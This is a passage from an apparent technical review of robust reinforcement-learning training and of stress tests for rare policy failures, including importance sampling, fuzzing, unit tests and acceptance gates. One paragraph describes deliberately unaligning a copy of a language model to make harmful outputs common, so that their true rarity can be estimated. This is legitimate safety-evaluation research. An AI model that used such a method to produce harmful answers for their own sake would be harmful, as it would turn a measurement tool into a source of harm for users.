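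The exaggeration compounds because robust training assumes the worst case can occur on every move. On a path of 20 such moves, allowing a slip chance of up to 3.5% is enough to keep the agent at home. A seemingly small safety margin on each step may therefore become a very large one over the whole task. If slips really can be that likely, staying at home may still be the right decision.

Exposure to disturbances doesn't always lower returns. Gu and colleagues tested PCRPO, an algorithm that balances reward against safety costs, on a simulated walking robot. It performed better with random disturbances to its actions or cost signal than without them. They suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance during training may improve performance overall, though this result comes from one algorithm and one robot.

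### Shifts outside the set

An uncertainty set can also be too narrow, or cover a wide range of the wrong variations, and so omit a condition the policy may face. The training objective then does not reward the policy for handling that condition. Any ability to handle it is a side effect of what the policy learned for other conditions.

In *RobustRLlib*, the domain randomization method DR-SAC trained walking robots with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values. The mildest of the four test levels uses values at the edges of that range, and the other three use values outside it. This may partly explain why the robust methods' lead shrinks, although DR-SAC is only one of the 14 and others fail for different reasons.

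Several shifts at once are harder still. The benchmark tested the strongest online method, ATLA-SA-PPO, and the strongest offline one, RORL, on combinations of shifts based on published robotics work. Both methods are designed for errors in observations, but the hopping robot faced changes in friction, mass and motor strength, together with pushes, motor noise and a delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds). Both methods fell below half of their nominal scores. Changes in dynamics lowered scores the most, but delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a late correction can make a balancing robot fall.

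The two methods also fell below half on the second task, in which a robot arm pushes an object. That result is harder to interpret because some combinations of mass and damping may make the task impossible for any policy. Some parts of the arm could have 0.03 to 32 times their normal mass, and joint damping could reach 1,800 times normal. The hopping robot's masses stayed within about 20% of normal, so its failures are more worrying.

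A policy trained against the right kind of disturbance may still do poorly when the disturbance is stronger or weaker than in training. Schott and colleagues trained policies against observation attacks of one fixed strength. Each policy did well at about that strength but much worse against significantly stronger or weaker attacks. Training against strong attacks doesn't cover weak ones, possibly because a policy trained only on badly distorted readings learns to give too little weight to accurate ones.

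A robust training objective can also omit the harm that matters. In the drawer task in *RobustRLlib*, a robot arm must pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimetres under 14 conditions outside the training ranges, including different friction and longer delays. DR-PPO, which adds domain randomization to PPO, and SPiDR-PPO both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. The testers also recorded a measure tied to the arm's joint limits and set a maximum for each episode. SPiDR-PPO stayed within that maximum in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO exceeded it in every episode.

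DR-PPO maximizes the task reward under varied physics, but its objective does not require it to stay within the cost budget. SPiDR-PPO trains with the budget as a constraint and adds a penalty where models' predictions of what happens next differ across the varied physics. The result shows that a success rate, even one measured under shifted conditions, can hide a complete failure on safety. Because the two objectives differ, it is not evidence that domain randomization damages joints. On a humanoid walking task in the same benchmark, the two highest-scoring policies survived only about a quarter of episodes with delayed actions.

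### A harder search for good policies

Training may fail to find a policy that does well throughout the uncertainty set, even if the set is right and such a policy exists. Changes in background colour are a clean example because they don't affect which action is best.

In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) trained agents to balance a pole on a cart from images. An agent trained on one-eighth of all possible background colours learned more slowly than one that saw only white, and an agent trained on half of all colours also performed worse. In a car-racing game, an agent trained on all colours failed to learn, as did a version trained only on the colours where it scored below average.

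To fix this, they trained the agents on one background and penalized differences between the network's internal features for the original image and a recoloured copy. These agents learned about as quickly as ordinary ones on the pole task and scored well across colours. The method works because the designer knows that colour is irrelevant. It would be a poor choice for changes in gravity or friction, which may require the robot to act differently.

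In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) study adversaries that falsify a policy's observations, but by too little to change the best action. Theory shows that one policy can then be optimal both with and without attacks. Yet when they trained four simulated robots against the strongest adversary, returns without attacks were 32% to 72% lower than with ordinary training.

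Robust training can get stuck at a poor policy because most algorithms make many small changes, each meant to raise the objective, and can stop when no small change improves the policy. Imagine a mediocre policy with a return of 40, an intermediate one with 60 and a good one with 88. Ordinary training can move from the first to the last because the return rises at each step. Suppose that under the strongest attack their returns are 35, 10 and 80. Robust training would then have to accept a drop from 35 to 10 before reaching 80, so it stays at the mediocre policy. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies ended at a poor solution of this kind.

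The remedy, BARPO, uses an adversary that picks the false observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, rather than the one that most reduces its return. Changed actions aren't always harmful, so fragile intermediate policies lose less return and the valley is shallower. BARPO also mixes the ordinary objective into training. The table gives returns without attacks and under the worst of six kinds of attack. Each return comes from a median result over 17 training runs.

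| Robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Strongest adversary, no attack | Strongest adversary, worst attack | BARPO, no attack | BARPO, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

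BARPO's policies faced the same limits on false observations, so good robust policies evidently existed and training against the strongest adversary failed to find them. BARPO still loses 4% of the ordinary return on HalfCheetah and 7% on Ant. The worst of six attacks may not be the worst possible, and returns under attack varied widely between episodes.

Both components of BARPO contribute. Training against the milder adversary alone gave returns 75% to 156% higher without attacks, and 4% to 209% higher in the worst case, than training against the strongest adversary. Li and colleagues also tried mixing the ordinary objective into training against the strongest adversary. On Ant, this restored the return without attacks to 5,390, but the worst-case return was 1,185, compared with 2,825 for BARPO. Results on HalfCheetah were similar. On Hopper and Walker2d, BARPO's worst-case advantage was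 much smaller, at 19% and 8%.

An adversary can also prevent a policy from learning. Schott and colleagues describe an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. If the attacker scrambles the agent's observations, crossing becomes nearly impossible. Better and worse attempts then earn the same low return, so training gets no signal about how to improve. In an open field, the same attack might do little harm because the agent has time to recover.

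They therefore adjust the attack to the situation. Let Q be the best return obtainable after a given action without attacks, and W the best obtainable under the worst allowed attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it can still obtain at least

W + α(Q − W)

If Q is 100 and W is 20, then α = 0.6 requires that a return of 68 remain possible. A separate network estimates the return at each attack strength, and the method uses these estimates to find the largest strength that meets the requirement. It then samples strengths mostly below that limit and occasionally above it. Attacks can therefore be stronger in the field than on the bridge.

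The choice of α also determines how cautious the policy becomes. Roughly, training will switch to a safer action if the improvement in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in ordinary conditions. This threshold is 1.5 points of worst-case improvement per point lost when α = 0.6, and about 0.43 points when α = 0.3.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on a simulated running robot, adding 30 million training steps after ordinary training. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave strong returns across the range of attack strengths, and 0.6 worked best. In the main comparison, the policy trained with 0.6 had higher returns than policies trained with random attack strengths at every tested strength, including zero. With other kinds of attack, some policies trained for a particular strength slightly outperformed it at that strength, but they did worse without attacks or against stronger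 ones. The experiments used three seeds, one robot and only attacks on observations, so it is still unknown how well the method handles changes in dynamics.

Both remedies weaken the adversary, and BARPO's worst-case returns rose as a result. A developer whose robust policy performs poorly should therefore check whether training got stuck before concluding that robustness and ordinary performance conflict. One way to check is to retrain with a weaker adversary and then test at the original strength.

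### Protection against unforeseen shifts

Some robust policies cope with changes that their designers left out of training. In *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025) trained policies to choose interventions in a simulated economy with households, firms, a central bank and a government. With ordinary training, the policies became noticeably less effective after small changes to the simulator. Adversarial training made them resilient to both the kinds of change used in training and unforeseen kinds.

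A likely explanation is that different causes can have similar effects. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* relies on this when it treats modelling errors as extra forces. Suppose a drone trains against pushes of up to 5 newtons in any direction. An unexpected extra load of 0.3 kilograms pulls it down with about 3 newtons, which is within the range it trained on. A 1-kilogram load pulls with almost 10 newtons, which is well outside that range. A delay in the controls acts like a force equal to the difference between the old command and the new one. This difference may be small in steady flight but far above 5 newtons in a sharp turn.

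The same reasoning may explain why ATLA-SA-PPO did well under corrupted actions after training on false observations. A false observation often leads to a wrong action, so the policy was already trained to recover from wrong actions. By contrast, the combined shifts on the hopping robot included delays and changes in dynamics that probably went well beyond the effects of the attacks used in training.

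The two sets of results also involve different comparisons. Agrawal and colleagues compare adversarial training with ordinary training when an unforeseen change occurs. The finding about target shifts in *RobustRLlib* concerns which robust method does best under each kind of change. A method can improve on ordinary training under a shift it doesn't target and still do worse than another robust method, or perform too poorly to use.

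The unforeseen changes in the economic study were also changes to a simulator, and a real economy could differ from that simulator in ways that resemble none of them. If overlapping effects explain the protection, it should depend on how closely a new shift's effect on the next state matches what the adversary could produce in training. Researchers could test this by measuring the protection and the closeness of the match in the same simulator.

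## How stress tests find rare failures

Developers have to find out how a trained policy fails, whichever objective they used. The simplest way is random testing, in which testers draw episodes at their assumed frequencies, run the policy and count the failures. If a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, testers need 1/p episodes on average to see the first failure, and they see none in n episodes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

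*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for the Go2 robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. At that rate, a 50-episode trial would show no failures about 98% of the time. Random testing takes far longer when failures must be even rarer. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one such accident per 100 million miles, and the company would have to drive at least that far to show this by random testing.

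### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato and colleagues wanted to focus testing on cases where failures were likely. They trained five policies for each of two simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid must stay standing from a given starting pose, and it fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. In the other, a car drives round a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. The median humanoid policy failed once in 110,000 episodes. It was trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, but even 300,000 random tests would have had about a 6.5% chance of finding no failures.

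Testers can choose the starting condition x (the pose or the track) but not the randomness that follows. Let f(x) be the chance that the policy fails from x. If testers knew f, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the policy repeatedly from the x where f is highest. But they have to learn f from data, and the finished policy provides almost none, since 300,000 more episodes would yield about three falls.

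Earlier versions of the same policy fell far more often, and the training process had already recorded when they fell. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network, the predictor, on those records, leaving out the beginning of training, when the policy fell constantly. The predictor takes in the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training algorithm was adding to the policy's actions, and it outputs a probability of failure.

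To search for a failure, the algorithm draws 10,000 starting poses from the ordinary distribution, picks the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and runs the policy from there. It repeats this until the policy falls. Scoring a pose takes far less computation than simulating an episode from it. For the driving task, the algorithm draws 1,000 tracks each time. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median over five policies with the range in brackets.

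| Search | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Rerunning starts that failed in training | No gain | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) |
| Learned predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the humanoid, using the predictor cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Rerunning old failures is a useful comparison because it needs no predictor. It often helped, but for one of the five humanoid policies, none of the old failing poses caused a fall any more. That policy had learned to handle those poses but could still fall from others.

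### Estimating the failure probability

A search that favours bad cases makes the policy look much worse than it is. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each result a weight. Write d(x) for how often a starting condition occurs in ordinary use and q(x) for how often the testers choose it. With C equal to 1 if an episode fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n test episodes is

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ W(x) C, where W(x) = d(x) / q(x)

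A condition that the testers choose 20 times too often counts for a twentieth each time. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true failure probability. This holds for any q that gives some chance to every condition from which the policy can fail.

The choice of q does affect how much the estimate varies from one test to the next. The part of the variance that depends on q is Σ d(x)² f(x) / q(x), and the smallest value comes from

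q(x) proportional to d(x) × √f(x)

If two conditions are equally common and one is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, the testers should choose that one 10 times as often as the other. Choosing it 100 times as often can be a bad mistake, though it may seem more natural.

Suppose storms make up 1% of a drone's flights, and the drone crashes on 9% of flights in storms and 0.01% of other flights. Its true failure probability is then almost exactly 1 in 1,000. The following table applies the variance formula to a test of 10,000 flights.

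| How testers choose the weather | Share of tests in storms | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At its real frequency | 1% | 32% |
| By the square-root rule | 23% | 13% |
| In proportion to the chance of a crash | 90% | 32% |

The last method produces over 800 crashes, compared with about 10 from random testing, but its estimate is no more accurate. Nearly all of its crashes happen in storms. Only about 990 flights are in ordinary weather, so nine times out of ten none of them crashes and the estimate is about 10% too low. In most of the remaining cases, one of them crashes, and its large weight roughly doubles the estimate. The square-root rule avoids this by leaving enough flights in ordinary weather. If the starting condition completely determined the outcome, f would always be 0 or 1, taking the square root would change nothing, and testers should choose only failing conditions.

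In practice nobody knows f, so Uesato and colleagues use the predictor's output instead. The algorithm draws a starting condition from the ordinary distribution, accepts it with probability √f(x), and runs the policy only if the condition is accepted. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. For driving, it needed 750 episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing.

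These gains, of 34 times and about 14 times, are far smaller than the gains in finding a single failure. A search can stop at the first failure, whereas a good estimate needs enough examples of every common way to fail. If the predictor gives very low scores to some group of failures, most tests will contain none of them, so a developer who runs the test once will usually get an estimate that is too low. The estimate is still unbiased, because a rare test will include one of these failures with an enormous weight.

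*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates rare errors in language models, limits the weights by mixing ordinary cases into the test. If a tenth of the cases come from the ordinary distribution, no weight can exceed 10. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against the humanoid's true failure rate, which they had measured with 20 million random episodes. The estimates approached that rate, so the predictor had not missed any large group of failures. Testers most need the method when running many episodes is impractical, but then they can't repeat this check.

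### Ranking policies that seem equally safe

Uesato and colleagues also used the method to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid policy, saved at even intervals during training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36, and an acceptance gate that required only zero falls would have accepted them all. Random testing had still not identified the best versions after 500,000 episodes. Testing with the predictor soon produced falls from the weak versions, and the version selected this way was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing typically selected.

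Choosing the last version would not have solved the problem. The team tested each version on 160,000 random episodes and found that reliability rose and fell during training, although average return usually keeps improving. They suggest that these failures occur too rarely during training for it to reduce them steadily.

### When strong policies fail differently

The method assumes that a strong policy fails in ways related to the failures of weaker ones. Uesato and colleagues give a simple example in which the chance of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g(x) is how hard starting condition x is for any version of the policy and h(θ) is how failure-prone version θ is overall. If the final version fails a thousand times less often than an earlier one, the predictor can learn g a thousand times faster from the earlier one. Its estimate of h for the final version may be badly wrong, but that error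 multiplies every score by the same number, so it doesn't change which tests are chosen.

Real policies don't follow this formula exactly, and how far they depart from it matters. For example, early versions of a drone policy might crash in gusts because they overcorrect. Training might fix this and leave a final version that crashes only when it loses its satellite signal while hovering, which the early versions handled. The predictor would then direct most of the tests to gusts. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final policy's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

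There are two partial safeguards. The humanoid predictor compares each pose with the most similar ones in its records and assigns a higher chance of failure to poses unlike any on record, so unfamiliar poses get tested more. Testers can also run random tests alongside the guided ones and use the random result if those tests find several failures. At worst, this takes twice as much testing as random testing alone.

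The same general approach has since spread beyond small simulated tasks. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two learned search methods, including adaptive stress testing, to a commercial self-driving truck system and found rare failures where random simulation had found none.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) deliberately make a worse version of a language model instead of using earlier versions. A language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, so even a fixed prompt can lead to a harmful answer once in a great many tries. The method changes the model's parameters until the unwanted event becomes common, samples answers from this altered copy, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. It trains the copy with a score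 that indicates how close the model is to the event, so it needs no examples of the event.

An answer's weight is harder to control than a starting pose's because it is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is 0.9, a 100-token answer has a weight of about 0.00003. The altered copy may also learn one easy way to produce the event and neglect others that matter more in the original model. The method therefore penalizes the copy for departing from the original, and increases the penalty when a few answers start to dominate the estimate.

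Yang and colleagues tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest group, below one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even after accounting for training the copy. The estimates are rough. When each estimate used 128 samples on the smaller of two models, 95% fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, averaged over events in this range. That is enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million one. Both models were small, at about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the team chose events whose true probability it could establish separately. It is not yet known how well the method handles a large model taking many actions in a row.

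### Fuzzing

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a program generates huge numbers of inputs, often by making small changes to earlier ones, and checks for crashes. Researchers have proposed many versions for learned policies, but they have usually tested each under its own conditions. Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five of them with random testing in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They gave each method five 12-hour runs in each of three environments: MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill; BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground; and CARLA, a detailed driving simulator with traffic and weather.

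A fuzzer can easily produce a situation that no policy could survive. Some of the combined changes in the robot-arm tests described earlier had the same problem. Kang and colleagues handled this by rerunning every failed case with a second, independently trained policy. They counted the failure only if the second policy succeeded, which proves that the case was solvable. The check also discards any solvable case that both policies fail, so it can hide weaknesses they share.

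The table gives the average number of distinct crashes per run, counting failure to finish in time as a crash. For the two harder environments, it also gives the number of kinds of crash, which the researchers counted by grouping similar trajectories.

| Method | MountainCar crashes | BipedalWalker crashes | BipedalWalker kinds | CARLA crashes | CARLA kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
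| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

Random testing beat four of the five guided methods on both simpler tasks, largely because it is faster. On BipedalWalker it ran about 445,000 cases in 12 hours, while SeqDivFuzz, which takes time to measure how unusual each case is, ran about 7,400. QDFuzz found crashes in 5.6% of its cases, compared with 1.8% for random testing, but ran fewer than a third as many cases. The CARLA simulator is slow, so every method ran roughly 2,000 cases there, and three of the five guided methods found more crashes than random testing. The CARLA results varied a lot between runs, so the exact order is uncertain. For a developer testing on a real robot, crashes per case matter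 more than crashes per hour.

These results are compatible with the enormous gains that Uesato and colleagues found, because the policies failed at very different rates. The policies in Kang and colleagues' benchmark failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random cases, while Uesato and colleagues' humanoid failed in fewer than 0.001%. Random testing is hard to beat when one case in 60 fails, and the benchmark doesn't show which fuzzer would do best on a policy that almost never fails.

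The number of crashes is also a poor measure of how much testers have learned. MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, but its 291 crashes in CARLA were of only two kinds, the fewest of any method. G-Model found 188 crashes of about ten kinds. MDPFuzz tends to search near cases that have already caused trouble, which quickly produces many variations on one weakness. The contrast is weaker on BipedalWalker, where MDPFuzz found 13 kinds. Variety also matters for repairs, since retraining on one method's crashes often made the policy worse against other methods.

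Kang and colleagues also compared the starting points from which each method produced crashes, and found almost no overlap between methods. So when one fuzzer stops finding new failures, another may still find more. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz ran out of cases to try within four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker, long before they had found all the failures.

### Tests written by hand

Automated search works best when a simulator can recognize failure and a good policy could handle any condition the search generates. Neither is guaranteed when the policy has to cooperate with a person. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) studied Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in pots and deliver soup. A search for the worst partner would find one that stands in front of the delivery counter forever. No policy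 could score with that partner, so a failure would reveal nothing about the policy being tested. Testing with real people was not much better, because their behaviour varied so much that the researchers would have needed huge samples.

The researchers borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where a programmer writes an awkward input and the correct output. First they listed situations that a good partner should handle, such as unusual objects on the counters or a partner who has stopped moving. They then turned each situation into concrete cases in which the right behaviour would be obvious to a person. Finally, they watched trained policies play and also played with them to find weaknesses they hadn't thought of.

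Some tests check whether the policy can handle an unusual kitchen state, for example by picking up a finished soup that somebody left on a counter. Others check whether it can handle an unusual partner, for example by moving aside for someone who insists on delivering the soup. A third group requires memory, since a policy can tell that its partner has left the keyboard only by noticing that the partner hasn't moved for a while. Each situation comes in several versions with small changes in position, because a learned policy may succeed in one and fail in another even though the difference shouldn't matter.

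No policy trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. To check that the tests were reasonable, the researchers also ran a hand-designed planning program, which scored 86% on odd kitchens and 95% on odd partners. It also scored 75% on the memory tests despite having almost no memory, so those tests evidently measure general competence as much as memory.

Test scores and average reward favored different changes to training. When training episodes began from positions taken from games between humans, test scores rose noticeably, while average reward with a separate set of simulated partners stayed the same or fell. Training with a mixture of two types of simulated partner raised the reward but left test scores about the same. A developer who looked only at reward would have rejected the first change and adopted the second. The rise in reward may mean little, because the partners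 used to measure it were a mixture of the same two types.

A unit-test score such as 65% does not measure the probability of failure, because it gives equal weight to situations that might arise every day and ones that might arise once a year. Knott and colleagues also left out situations in which the right behaviour was debatable, and these may include some of the most important ones when the partners are human. They say that even a perfect score would not show that a policy is robust.

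### Tests imagined by a video model

All these tests need either a simulator or a real robot. Simulators often model events like spilling coffee beans poorly, and real trials are slow. A video world model is a neural network that takes camera images and a planned series of robot actions, and generates a video of what might happen next. The same actions can lead to different videos, depending on the random noise the model starts from. If a spill is possible but unlikely, most videos won't show one.

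*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for the noise that produces a bad outcome. The tester describes the outcome in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". A second model, which can interpret video, scores how well the generated video matches the description. The algorithm adjusts the noise to raise that score and repeats the process 10 times for robot arms or 20 times for driving. Without a restriction, it could force a spill into almost any video, so it also penalizes noise that no longer looks like an ordinary random draw.

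The team first tried the method on a toy car whose true behaviour they knew. At each moment, the car had a 20% chance of turning the opposite way from the command. They simulated each of 5,000 action sequences 10,000 times to see whether the car could enter a forbidden circle. The steered videos flagged most of the sequences that could fail and rarely flagged the others. Without the penalty on unusual noise, false alarms became common.

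Seo and colleagues tested whether the model could predict 100 recorded failures on real robot arms from the first images and the planned actions. With steering, the model detected 94% of the failures, up from 54%, but it also predicted failure for some attempts that had succeeded. The researchers argue that these are not necessarily false alarms, because a risky attempt can still succeed, and many of the flagged attempts looked risky to them. This is plausible, but a single success can't show whether an attempt was risky. Repeating the flagged actions many times on the real robot would show how many of the alarms were justified. Without that, the 94% is hard to interpret, because a method that always predicted failure would detect 100% of failures.

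The model can generate videos only of what it has learned. A driving model with no collisions in its training data could not produce one even when steered toward it, and in one example the other car vanished. The team had to train the models further on collisions and failed robot attempts before the method worked, so it requires existing recordings of roughly the right kind of failure. The scoring model can also wrongly give a high score to a video that has hardly changed. The search is slow for now, taking about half an hour for one driving case.

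### What each test can reveal

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | How often the policy fails under the assumed conditions | Failures too rare to appear in the number of episodes run |
| Predictor with importance weights | Rare failures and their total probability | Failures unlike those of weaker versions |
| Fuzzing | Large numbers of failing cases that nobody had to write | Weaknesses away from where that method searches, and how often its cases would occur in use |
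| Unit tests | Whether the policy handles a specific situation with a clear right answer | Situations that nobody thought of or could agree on |
| Video world model | Possible bad outcomes of planned actions, without running the robot | Outcomes missing from the model's training data, and how likely any outcome is |

Only random testing and importance sampling produce a failure probability, and that probability depends on the assumed frequency of each condition. Importance sampling has the further advantage that testers can change those frequencies afterwards and recompute the weights without repeating the tests. If storms turn out to make up 2% of the drone's flights instead of 1%, the same 10,000 test flights give a new estimate of about 1.9 crashes per 1,000 flights.

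## How test results become a decision to accept or reject a policy

Developers can decide whether a policy is good enough to release by comparing its measured failure probability with the threshold in an acceptance gate. This works only if they fix the threshold before they see the results, because afterwards they can nearly always find one that the favoured policy meets.

### The parts of a gate

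A complete gate has five parts. The last column fills them in for the delivery drone.

| Part | What the developers decide | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution tested | Which conditions the test episodes come from, and how often each occurs | Flights in storms |
| Definition of failure | What the testers measure, and what counts as bad | A low average return |
| Threshold | How good the result must be | An average of at least −50 |
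| Confidence level | How sure the testers must be before they accept | A policy exactly at −50 passes at most 5% of the time |
| Consequence of rejection | What happens to a policy that fails | The old software keeps flying |

In the drone table, policy A returns −300 in storms, B returns 0 and C returns 60. The gate rejects A. B has a higher overall average than C, 93.15 against 69.9, so the developers release B. They would make the same choice with any threshold above −300 and no higher than 0. A threshold above 0 but no higher than 60 would leave only C, and one above 60 would reject all three. Setting the threshold is therefore a choice about risk, much like choosing a robust objective.

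The table treats the storm returns as known, but testers have to estimate them from flights that vary. If storm returns have a standard deviation of 100, the average over 44 storm flights has a standard error of about 15. To keep the 5% limit, the testers should then require a measured average of about −25 or better, which B achieves about 95% of the time. If the testers drew the weather at its real frequency, they would need about 4,400 flights to get 44 storms, so a stress-test suite draws storms on purpose.

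If the baseline objective yields B-like policies in only one run out of 20, the developers will need 20 runs on average to get one that passes. If it yields only policies like A, the gate rejects every candidate. The developers then have to change the training or narrow the conditions of use. Narrowing the conditions could work well for A. If the drone stays on the ground in storms, A becomes the better policy again, provided that the forecasts are reliable and customers will wait.

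### How many clean episodes are enough

For serious failures, a common gate requires a run of test episodes without a single failure. The formula for random testing, (1 − p)ⁿ, gives the chance that a policy with failure probability p passes. To show at 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, the testers need a policy at exactly 0.1% to pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

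That makes 2,995 clean episodes. A handy approximation is 3/p, here 3,000.

This gate is hard on good policies. One whose true failure probability is 0.01%, ten times better than required, still has at least one failure in 2,995 episodes about 26% of the time. Allowing a failure or two, and running more episodes to compensate, gives the same protection against bad policies and rejects fewer good ones:

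| Failures allowed | Episodes needed | Chance of rejecting a policy that fails 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 26% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 8% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 3% |

The developers must pick a row before they start testing. Suppose they plan for zero failures, see one, and then continue to 4,740 episodes to try to qualify under the next row. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

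The 95% confidence level limits how often a policy at the threshold passes, but it doesn't directly limit the share of accepted policies that are bad. If one candidate in 20 has a failure probability of 0.01% and the rest have 0.1%, then 56% of the policies that pass the zero-failure gate have the higher failure probability. A developer with a poor training method therefore has more reason to doubt a pass than one with a good method.

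### Several candidates

The risk of wrongly accepting a policy rises when developers test many policies and release whichever passes. If they test 20 candidates that each fail exactly 0.1% of the time and each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

One correction is to divide the permitted 5% among the 20 candidates. Each then needs 5,989 clean episodes to pass, and the gate rejects a policy with a 0.01% failure rate about 45% of the time. Another approach needs only the original 2,995 clean episodes. The developers choose the most promising candidate on one set of episodes, then put only that candidate through the gate on fresh episodes. This works only if they accept a rejection. If they then try the runner-up and the next one, they are again testing many candidates, and 2,995 episodes for each are no longer enough.

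### How a suite wears out

A simulator can draw new episodes for every candidate, but many suites are fixed, such as sets of recorded drives or hand-written cases. Each score on a fixed suite gives the developers some information about its cases. Even without training on those cases directly, they can end up with a policy that fits them and does no better elsewhere.

An extreme example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a suite has 1,000 fixed situations in which a drone must pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and only one side is safe. A developer submits 500 lists of random guesses and sees only the total score of each. The developer keeps the lists that score above half, swaps left and right in the others, and then takes the majority answer for each situation. The resulting list scores about 71% on the suite. In new situations, the developer would still be guessing and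 would be right half the time.

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that limits how much developers learn about hidden test cases each time they ask for a score. It keeps one open set of cases, which developers may use freely, and one hidden set, and it computes each score on both. If the two scores are close, it returns the one from the open set, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the hidden cases. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the hidden score with some noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the developers need a new hidden set.

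With high probability, every answer Thresholdout gives is close to the true average over the distribution that the cases came from, even if each question depends on earlier answers. The total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, but the number that expose a difference between the training and hidden sets can grow only roughly with the square of that size. In one experiment with purely random labels, reusing an ordinary hidden set gave an estimated accuracy above 60%, while Thresholdout's estimate stayed near the true 50%.

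Blum and Hardt (2015) designed *The Ladder* for competition leaderboards, and it gives a weaker guarantee. It publishes a new score, rounded, only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a set step. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again. If the leaderboard in the guessing example starts at 50% with a step of 6 points, there is less than a 5% chance that any of the 500 random lists changes it, so the developer most likely has nothing to combine.

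The Ladder guarantees that the published score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. It makes no promise about the others. With k submissions and n test cases, the error is at most on the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

For 500 submissions and 1,000 cases, this is about 0.24, or 24 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. With a million cases, it is about 2.7 points. The mechanism may do much better than its guarantee, as it does against random guesses, but a developer can't rely on that.

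Both methods suit success rates, where an error of one or two percentage points is tolerable. They are little help when the limit on failures is 0.1%, because the permitted error would be larger than the limit. Developers need fresh episodes for such a gate. The next section discusses the separate decision of whether to also train on the cases that a gate reveals.

### Compressing a large suite

Running thousands of cases on every candidate can be impractical, especially if the cases are long or involve people. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) proposes RPOSST, an algorithm that picks a few cases whose weighted average score comes close to a policy's score on the whole suite.

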